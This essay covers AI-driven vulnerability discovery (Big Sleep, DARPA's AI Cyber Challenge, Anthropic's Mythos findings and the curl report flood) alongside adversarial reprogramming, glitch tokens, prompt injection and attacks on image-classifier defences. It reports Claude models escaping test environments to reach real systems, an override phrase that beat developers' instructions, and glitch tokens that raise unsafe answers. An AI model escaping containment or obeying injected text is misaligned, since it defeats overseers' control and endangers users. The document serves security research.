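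Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with one particular sequence of four bytes. A random guess is right once in 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, tries. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, a correct first byte makes it run the code that checks the second, so the fuzzer keeps that input and mutates it further. If each mutation sets one of the four bytes to a random value, the next correct byte takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, and all four take about 4,096. Blaze's attack on master-keyed locks worked for the same reason. If the program compares all four bytes in one operation, a partly correct guess reaches no new code, so the fuzzer has to guess all four at once.

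A crash is a convenient sign of a flaw because the operating system detects it automatically, nobody has to write a specification of correct behaviour, and the saved input lets the programmer reproduce the failure. But many flaws never cause a crash. Dullien's linked-list server kept running normally while it gave the attacker the defender's secret. A program can also let the wrong person log in without crashing.

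Testers can catch more errors by running the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't. This exposes many silent memory errors, but not other kinds of error. The tool also misses errors that occur only on inputs the fuzzer never tries. A fuzzer may run a line of code millions of times without trying the one unusual value that makes the line dangerous.

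### Big Sleep

A language model can read code and guess what might go wrong, which a fuzzer can't do. Google moved from fuzzing to language models in stages. In 2023 its Chrome security team used language models to help fuzzers cover more code. In 2024 it worked with Project Zero on Naptime, which gave a model specialised tools for vulnerability research. Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, followed. It had found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*.

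Google described the discovery by its Big Sleep model as the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. According to ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*, the claim is narrow because other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaws.

In 2025, Google's threat analysts saw signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into a great deal of other software, but they couldn't identify the flaw. Techzine reports that the AI agent Big Sleep found it, although years of fuzzing and manual inspection had not. Google Cloud believes this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly stop a planned attack. Outsiders can check the flaw but can't verify Google's account of what the attackers intended.

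Google published a first batch of 20 findings from its Big Sleep agent in open-source software in August 2025. A company spokesperson told Dataconomy that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that an expert then checked it before Google reported it. Reproducing a flaw shows that it is real, and the expert can judge whether it is worth a maintainer's time.

In early 2026, Google's Chrome team built a system in which Gemini, Google's language model, searches the browser's code. By late July, Google had fixed more than 1,800 security bugs in Chrome that year, SecurityWeek reports. It fixed 1,072 of them in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. The totals include bugs that people found by other means, but Google attributes the increase to AI.

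### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a more controlled test, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws with no human help. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the challenge, calls it the largest competition so far for systems of this kind. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems analysed 54 million lines of code from real open-source projects. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they knew what there was to find. A system could prove it had found a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it.

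In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts these against 70 known flaws, which gives 77% found and 61% patched. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, the health agency that co-sponsored the contest, uses the final's 63 challenges as the total, which matches the 86% and 68% that DARPA also published. By these higher figures, the systems had improved from 37% found and 25% patched at the semifinal a year earlier, although the final used different and more varied code.

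The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The maintainers had independently found and fixed one at about the same time. The teams supplied 11 patches for the unplanted flaws, all for Java programs.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task and compares it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But a successful task could be a proof, a patch or an assessment of somebody else's warning, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found, including the cost of the patches.

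DARPA then offered $1.4 million in bonuses for using the systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

### What the Mythos models found

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at computer security. It gave the model to selected companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software first.

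Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a method much like Weissman's flaw hypothesis method from the time-sharing era. The model works on a copy of a program in an isolated environment. It ranks the program's files by how likely each is to contain a flaw. It then reads the code, guesses what could go wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report with a proof of concept. A second copy of the model filters out reports that are wrong or trivial, and human experts check the most serious ones before Anthropic contacts the maintainers.

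Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. They had sent Mozilla 112 reports that an earlier model produced about its Firefox browser, and every one described a real flaw. The same accuracy can't be assumed for reports of mistakes in a program's logic, because automatic checks are unusually reliable for memory errors.

The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let a remote attacker crash a machine. Another had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16 years, although researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such libraries. Carlini and colleagues didn't think an attacker could easily do much with the FFmpeg flaw.

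A thousand runs on OpenBSD found the oldest bug and produced several dozen other findings, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but the total is the fairer figure because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Anthropic then scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were high or critical. In April, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, so that earlier sample probably made its ratings look more accurate than they were.

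Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the open-source findings. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws, before any checking | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, and warns that these may include false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the share confirmed as real, 94.2%, includes duplicates and findings that maintainers decided not to fix. A second report of the same flaw doesn't help a maintainer, even if it is correct.

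The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the total for all of Project Glasswing much higher, at 129,000 or more verified flaws by October. Presumably most of these are in the partner companies' own software, where outsiders can't check them. Mozilla, one partner that has given details, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing the model.

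Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. It also objects that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full report. Once the report is public, anyone can check that it produces the same code. A match shows that Anthropic wrote the report before publishing the hash, but not that the report is correct.

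VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* in 2026. It had traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. These made up about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers were known to have used only two of them. VulnCheck also found just 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, which is hard to reconcile with the 629 on the dashboard.

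VulnCheck is right that the count of 37,966 findings is a poor measure of success, because nobody outside Anthropic has examined most of them. The small number of attacks is weaker evidence against the project, because the aim was to prevent attacks. If a maintainer repairs a flaw before attackers learn of it, that flaw will never appear in the count of attacks.

Other searches show a similar drop from findings to confirmed flaws. Google's security subsidiary Mandiant ran its own AI search tool for ten months and got tens of thousands of findings, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. Twelve had CVE numbers by August 2026, and another dozen were pending. This count understates what the tool found, since flaws in a company's private code don't normally get CVE numbers.

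### False reports and the curl project

Somebody has to read every report of a flaw, including the worthless ones. An AI model can write a convincing description of a nonexistent flaw in seconds, but maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, may need hours to refute it.

The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program that a great many devices and applications use, and which used to pay rewards for vulnerability reports. According to LWN's account of one of his talks, lead developer Daniel Stenberg tried several ways to discourage people from submitting whatever a chatbot had told them. He asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them publicly helped somewhat, but not enough.

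In January 2026, curl received seven submissions within sixteen hours and 20 in the first weeks of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of that month to remove the incentive to send rubbish. He still thought AI could be useful for the work. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a collection of commentary on the decision, notes that he knew of more than a hundred good reports produced with AI's help. Unlike the people who sent rubbish, those who produced the good reports had checked the tool's output.

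The reports have since improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers who once received mostly "slop" now get high-quality reports. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but curl's maintainers volunteered for the service, OSS Scanner, in October 2026.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that their first results arrived on 5 November in one email, which listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's analysis rated one of the vulnerabilities as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Each came with a way to reproduce it, and many came with a suggested patch. Stenberg thought this was a lot to receive at once, but reasoned that other people with capable models would otherwise have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

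VulnCheck found that by 9 November the curl team had published 34 of the reports. The team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. So about a quarter of the 25 assessed claims were confirmed, far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. One reason is that OSS Scanner sends its findings without human review, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. Maintainers also apply a stricter test than reviewers, who may accept that a bug is real even when the maintainer decides that no attacker could gain anything from it. Even so, a rejected report with a working reproduction is more useful than the reports that led curl to stop paying rewards, because the maintainers can run the reproduction.

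### Whether defenders should train AI agents to hack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders have relied on attackers being short of skilled labour. An attack is worth attempting if p × V > c, where p is its chance of success, V is the attacker's gain if it succeeds and c is the cost of trying. An attack on a small business with a one in a thousand chance of yielding $5,000 is therefore worth trying only if each attempt costs less than $5. No expert works for that little, so small and obscure targets have been fairly safe from tailored attacks. An AI agent could attack thousands of targets at once for less than that per attempt, and the attacker could still profit if most attempts failed.

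Zhuo and colleagues don't expect the safeguards that AI companies build into their models to prevent this. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, and an agent can carry out an attack as a series of steps that each look harmless. They want defenders to develop strong attacking agents before attackers do. Researchers would first build better tests of hacking ability, then train agents on realistic practice networks, where a program can check whether an attack worked. The attacking agents would stay inside closed, audited networks, and developers would use their discoveries to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws.

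The paper also considers reasons for doubt. Attackers may avoid tools that are unreliable or easy to detect, and AI progress may stall. Zhuo and colleagues answer that criminals have often adopted cheap, imperfect tools, and that planning for a stall would be risky. Events since February have supported both answers. The best agent in their survey reproduced 28.9% of the flaws in CyberGym, a test built from known vulnerabilities, and by October Anthropic reported scores above 85%. Anthropic's *Security* news page also lists a September report on criminals and other hostile groups trying to use Claude over the previous eight months.

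But the same progress weakens the case for training specialised attackers. Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If such improvements produce models that are good at hacking anyway, defenders can use those models, and deliberate training would mainly bring the danger sooner.

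It may also be hard to separate defensive skill from offensive skill. In one Firefox experiment, Anthropic's previous model turned flaws it had found into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, which suggested that the ability to find flaws could safely be treated as defensive. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. An agent that only finds flaws is also useful to an attacker, because another model can write the exploit.

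Closed networks can also fail. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. Zhuo and colleagues' plan depends on preventing this with agents that have been trained to be better at breaking into systems.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, and cite fuzzing as a precedent. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now run them continuously on important open-source software. They are less confident about the next few years, and think attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly. Defenders can search their code before they publish it, but they have to fix the flaws they find and get users to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody hasn't patched. Attackers are also increasingly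 likely to find the same flaws as defenders. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that flaws are being rediscovered more often, and gives this as a reason for allowing maintainers less time to fix a flaw before it is published.

How much a search helps defenders therefore depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws it finds. Businesses that used another Anthropic model to search their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

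## A repurposed image classifier and anomalous tokens in language models

The flaws in the previous section were in code that people had written, and a maintainer could usually say what the code should have done. That is harder to say for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its weights, often millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts to fit examples, and nobody decides what each weight is for. In 2018 three researchers got image classifiers to perform tasks unrelated to their training, and in 2023 two others came across strings of text that a language model couldn't repeat. Both discoveries resemble weird machines, but neither fully fits Dullien's definition.

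### A picture frame that works as a program

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label for it. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) started with six classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. They wanted to make each one count squares instead, without changing its weights.

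They drew between one and ten white squares in a picture 36 pixels wide and placed it in the middle of another, 299 pixels wide. A coloured pattern, the same for every set of squares, filled the rest of the larger picture, which was more than 98% of its area. To read the answers, they assigned a number to each of the first ten ImageNet labels, which had nothing to do with counting, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

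If f is the classifier, h is the step that puts the frame around a small picture x, and k is the step that translates a label into a number, the aim is

k(f(h(x))) = g(x),

where g(x) is the number of squares in x. To find a frame that achieved this, they used the ordinary method for training a network but applied it to the pixels of the frame instead of the weights. The method repeatedly calculates how a small change to each pixel would make the right labels more likely, and changes the pixels accordingly. It needs access to the weights. Once the frame is finished, using it takes almost no work, because the classifier does nearly all of the computing.

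They made other frames for recognising handwritten digits and for sorting small photographs into ten classes. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on each task.

| Task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| Handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| Small photographs in ten classes | 58.6% to 69.1% |
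| Handwritten digits, untrained networks | 10.3% to 45.4% for five, 93% for the sixth |

The researchers measured the accuracies for digits and photographs on images they had not used to make the frames, so memorised answers don't explain the results. Shuffling the digits removed any resemblance to photographs but hardly changed the accuracy, which suggests that the networks weren't relying on such a resemblance. A standard defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake, didn't prevent the repurposing. A network trained with that defence recognised digits about as well as the same kind of network without it.

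Elsayed and colleagues worried mainly about people stealing computing power or using a service for purposes its provider forbids. For example, someone might make a photo service solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. This threat was limited in their experiments, since anyone who has a network's weights can already run the network on their own computer.

### How a fixed pattern can change the task

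The frame never changes, so it can alter how a network treats the squares only if the network is nonlinear. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which gives

output = (contribution of the squares) + (contribution of the frame).

The second term is the same for every picture. It could make the model favour one label, but it couldn't change how the model processes the squares.

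A common kind of unit in neural networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. For example, if the squares contribute between −1 and 1 to a unit's total, a frame that contributes −5 makes the unit output zero whatever the squares look like, while a frame that contributes nothing leaves the unit's response to the squares unchanged. A frame can therefore switch off some units and leave others working, which changes what the network computes.

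Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, used this mechanism in a proof about two-layer networks with random weights. They divided the units into those that help with a new task and those that hinder it, then constructed a pattern that adds nothing to the helpful units and a large negative number to the others. Such a pattern exists when the network has no more units than inputs. For a simple two-class task, and under some conditions on its difficulty, the expected accuracy approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows. Real image classifiers have many more layers, so the proof shows one way reprogramming can work but doesn't establish that the frames used on those classifiers work this way.

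The random weights matter because Elsayed and colleagues got poor results with untrained networks and concluded that the original training was important, though they also suspected a more mundane cause, such as badly scaled weights. Englert and Lazić found evidence for a mundane cause in the networks' normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers have no effect. Englert and Lazić left the weights random but passed 50 images of random noise through each network to record averages. Five of their six networks then recognised 89% to 92% of handwritten digits, and the sixth recognised 72%.

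These results are still lower than those of the trained networks. The two experiments also used slightly different sets of networks, and Englert and Lazić got their best results by blending each digit faintly into the pattern instead of putting it in the centre. But a network clearly doesn't need training to be reprogrammable. Englert and Lazić also proved that training can even prevent reprogramming. If a two-layer network trains for long enough on certain neatly separated data, there are new tasks on which no pattern does much better than guessing.

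### Model reprogramming

Other researchers soon found constructive uses for the technique. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) describes how a developer can keep an existing model unchanged and train only two additions, one that converts new data into the model's input format and one that translates its outputs. This suits fields with little data because the additions have far fewer parameters to train than a whole network.

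In one study, researchers used an ImageNet classifier to identify autism from correlations in activity between brain regions. In such a system, the labels "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" might together mean autism, and another group of labels its absence. The researchers reported the best accuracy achieved on that task up to then. Another team converted a model for spoken commands into a classifier for other signals that vary over time, such as heart recordings. It matched or beat the best comparison method on 19 of 30 datasets. Others have adapted language models to work with proteins.

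The autism researchers also showed that reprogramming a model doesn't require access to its weights. For about $20, they adapted two commercial image-moderation services and a traffic-sign classifier to several medical tasks, using only the outputs any customer would receive. This makes the original worry about misuse more realistic, although a customer who pays for each query isn't stealing computing power.

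Chen gives a theoretical result that partly explains why this works:

error on the new task ≤ error on the original task + 2√K × D.

K is the number of labels, and D measures how much the network's internal representations of the converted data and the original data differ. With 1,000 labels, 2√K is about 63, so the formula guarantees little unless D is very small. The formula is a reason to choose a well-trained model and to convert the new data so that the model represents it much like the original data. Englert and Lazić's findings are consistent with the formula. A random network makes large errors on any original task, so the formula sets no useful limit on its error on the new task, but the actual error can still be low.

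### Strings that a language model could not repeat

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, parts of words or single characters. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Training adjusts the embeddings, and tokens with related meanings usually end up with similar ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

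At SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. As part of this, they grouped the token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre, expecting it to indicate what the cluster was about. Instead they kept finding the same irrelevant strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

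Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that the tokens that had caught their attention were the ones closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. They had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had embeddings close to zero. They found little about the strings through a web search, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it reliably answered "distribute".

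They then tested the whole vocabulary by asking a version of GPT-3 to repeat each token, which left a few thousand possible failures. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which reduced the number to 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused", mostly fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "ignty", which it repeated as "sovereignty". The other 133 were "truly weird". ChatGPT stalled on these or produced an unrelated word, while GPT-3 might evade the request, spell out a different word or insult the user. The vocabulary is small enough to test every token this way, but the method would be impractical for ordered pairs of tokens, of which there are about 2.5 billion.

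Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the web text used to build the tokeniser was rawer than the text used to train the models. Readers added evidence for this in the comments on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, the post's copy on the forum LessWrong. They traced several of the strings to usernames on a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of such comments.

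GPT-2's tokeniser built its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token, so a username that appeared often enough became a token. Before training the model, the developers presumably filtered out comments that contained only a number. This left the model with an embedding for each username but almost no examples of its use, so training hardly changed the embedding from its random starting values.

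Some of the comments may have survived the filter. When asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan", ChatGPT answered "182", and one reader suggested that the model had learned to treat these names as numbers because it had been trained on them only among numbers. This is consistent with the tokens being very rare in training but not absent.

Another reader thought the discovery was just a case of "hubness", the tendency of a few points in a space with many dimensions to be the nearest neighbours of many others. Hubness might explain why the same tokens kept turning up near the cluster centres, but not why the models couldn't repeat them. Being near the average also isn't a reliable sign of an anomalous token. In the largest version of GPT-2, Rumbelow and Watkins found that these tokens tended to be as far from the average as possible.

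By 14 February 2023, less than two weeks after the post appeared, ChatGPT seemed to have stopped behaving this way, although other OpenAI models still did.

### From a curiosity to a routine check

One LessWrong reader suggested automating the search, as fuzzers do for ordinary software, but noted that code coverage doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. A network runs much the same code for every input, so coverage is little help in finding unusual inputs.

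Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a better way to identify anomalous tokens, using the model's weights. Tokens that rarely or never appear in training end up with distinctive embeddings. Their method examines the vocabulary and the weights to list suspicious tokens, then prompts the model to check whether it can't produce them. They found such tokens in many models, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, and confirmed that the tokens their method flagged were rare in training data. The method is weaker for closed models, because outsiders can't read the weights. Land and Bartolo advise developers to prepare the tokeniser's text and the model's training text in the same way, which would remove the main cause of these tokens.

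*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three other methods for finding anomalous tokens. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of similar embeddings, GlitchProber looks for unusual activity in the model's middle layers, and GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model's next prediction especially uncertain.

Newer models still have anomalous tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, though the evidence for GPT-6 is a user's bug report. They tested every token in ten models with public weights and classed between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. These percentages don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because Tang and colleagues count a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters.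 Their total therefore includes tokens that a model can repeat.

The wider definition does include some failures that matter in practice. Given the string "fortawesome", which belongs to an icon library, one of the models described a game about building forts. When Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time. Repairing the tokens reduced this to 6.1%. The repair changes only how the same text is represented as tokens, so most of the unsafe answers seem to have depended on the glitch tokens.

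One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the rule that creates it, so that the tokeniser leaves the text in smaller pieces. On two models this repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, but it broke so many normal tokens that both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. For example, deleting "rastructure" also stopped the tokeniser from building "Infrastructure", which had worked properly.

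Tang and colleagues instead leave the tokeniser unchanged and replace each glitch token in its output with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text. They test several sequences for each token and keep the one that works best. This repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and left the normal ones unchanged. It can't repair a token that has no alternative spelling, which was the case for 5% of the glitch tokens in one model. Developers also have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever they retrain the model, and rebuilding it takes up to about two hours on eight graphics processors.

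### Whether a neural network is a weird machine

Elsayed and colleagues compared reprogrammed networks to weird machines, but noted that the attacker controls only the network, not the computer it runs on. The comparison is reasonable in one important respect, which is that the network carries out its normal operations while the attacker's input determines what they compute. The frame acts as the program and the squares as its data.

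But Dullien's definition also requires a way to tell weird states from sane ones. He could do this for the password server because three rules described exactly what it should do. Nobody has written such rules for an image classifier. Its designers wanted a photograph of an ostrich to produce the label "ostrich", but they had no correct label in mind for ten squares in a coloured frame. So "ostrich" is not a wrong answer to that picture, and nothing shows that the network has left its intended states.

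A classifier of this kind also keeps no memory of earlier pictures, so an attacker can't use one input to corrupt its state and another to exploit the corruption. Englert and Lazić's results raise a further difficulty, because their random networks had no intended task, yet a suitable pattern made them recognise digits. Whether a network can be reprogrammed therefore can't depend on a gap between what a designer wanted and what the network does.

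Anomalous tokens come closer to Dullien's idea of a weird state. As a language model processes text, it computes internal values that affect everything it produces next. An anomalous token introduces an embedding that training has barely adjusted, and the model then applies its normal operations to it. But Rumbelow and Watkins couldn't control the results well enough to program anything, so their finding was more like a crash during fuzzing than a working exploit.

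Researchers can avoid part of the problem by specifying one narrow property instead of everything the system is intended to do. A program can check whether a model can repeat every token in its vocabulary, so the search for anomalous tokens was easy to automate. Checking that a classifier is used only on ordinary photographs would be much harder, because somebody would first have to define an ordinary photograph.

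### Instructions, data and the software around the model

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison between attacks on language models and attacks on software. It compares the search for ways around a model's safeguards to the search for unknown software flaws, and safety training to the security measures that engineers added to the internet after building it. Its most detailed comparison is between memory corruption and prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions.

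The early overflow attacks were possible because instructions and data shared the same memory. A language model similarly receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence of tokens, with no strict boundary between them. Williams-King and colleagues report that one simple phrase could override developers' instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. OpenAI then introduced a defence that gives some instructions priority over others, but attackers continued to exploit the confusion between instructions and data.

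They conclude that patching one attack at a time will keep failing, and that developers should design models for security from the start. Software engineers have done something similar with memory-safe programming languages, which prevent most memory errors instead of trying to stop attackers from exploiting them. But these languages can rely on an exact rule about which memory a program may use, and no comparable rule determines which sentences in an email are instructions and which are only information. People also want assistants to follow some instructions in the text they provide. LangSec's advice to simplify the input language is similarly hard to apply, because these models are useful for their ability to handle ordinary language.

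In *Weird Machine Compositors*, Cohen and Fogel (2026), of the company Pillar Security, look for the weird machine in the software around the model. They study orchestration platforms, which connect AI models to databases, email and other services, and often hold the passwords for all of them. Users can customise these platforms with short expressions that the platform runs as code, and many platforms try to keep this safe by blocking a list of dangerous operations. Cohen and Fogel argue that everything the programming language allows and the list omits becomes part of an attacker's instruction set. The language also keeps gaining features, so the list can become less complete even if defenders fix every known gap.

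Cohen and Fogel tested this on one widely used platform. Its developers repaired the reported flaws quickly and competently, but the researchers kept finding new ones, including one that avoided all nine security fixes in a major update. They describe this as proof that such lists can't work. The repeated failures are strong evidence against this platform's approach, but the general claim depends more on Cohen and Fogel's argument about growing languages.

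They also describe a problem that arises only when two components are combined. One component may correctly treat a stranger's text as data and pass it on, and the next may treat anything it receives from inside the system as trustworthy. The text gains authority at each step without anyone deciding to trust it. Safeguards on the AI model can't prevent this if the attacker takes control before the text reaches the model.

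Dullien's theory fits this software much better than it fits a neural network, because the programming language has a written specification and the platform has a clear security property: a stranger's text must not gain access to the stored passwords. Cohen and Fogel recommend replacing the list of forbidden operations with a short list of permitted ones. This is close to LangSec's advice, and it is practical here because most users need only simple expressions. The change protects the platform from hostile code, but it doesn't stop a model from following hostile instructions written in ordinary English.

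## Breaking published defences for image classifiers

Elsayed and colleagues had to cover almost the whole picture to give an image classifier a new task, but an attacker who only wants a wrong label can change a picture so little that people don't notice. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a model misclassifies. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences since 2013, and many failed as soon as somebody attacked them properly.

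### Following the gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier had labelled correctly with 88% confidence. The classifier labelled an altered copy, which looked the same to people, as guacamole with 99% confidence.

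Attackers find these changes much as Elsayed and colleagues found their frames, by applying the training method to the pixels instead of the weights. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are, while the attacker adjusts the pixels to increase it. In a common version of the method, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, each step is

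xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y))).

Here xᵢ is the picture after i steps, y is its correct label and L is the loss. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The attacker keeps only the sign of this rate, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount α. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, Proj moves it back to that limit. A common value of ε for colour photographs is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

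Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had used a single step of size ε in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They thought the method worked because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with weights w₁ to wₙ for its n pixels, the attacker can shift the output by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

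This shift can be large when there are many pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than ε.

Carlini was surprised by how easy it could be to find flaws in these defences. An attacker can use a classifier's gradient to work out how to change every pixel at once. Someone looking for bugs in a compiled program has no gradient to follow, and a fuzzer reports little more than whether an input reached new code.

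### Why a weak test makes a defence look strong

Researchers usually measure a defence by its accuracy under attack, the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly. If R(a) is the accuracy under attack a, the figure that matters is the lowest one that any permitted attack could produce:

R* = min R(a) ≤ R(a).

A single attack gives only an upper limit on the defence's true accuracy under attack. If a paper reports 80%, the defence may be strong or the attack may be poor.

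Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, though none came with a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples, and their more modest claims held up, with 47% and 15% accuracy under attack.

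One of the seven defences converted each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. The designers combined this with training on adversarial examples and measured 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked the unmodified defence, using a smooth approximation of the conversion only to calculate the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% achieved by training on adversarial examples alone. The designers had trained their network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

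An adaptive attack avoids this mistake. The attacker designs it after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, and is limited only by the threat model. If the defence then changes, the attack has to change too.

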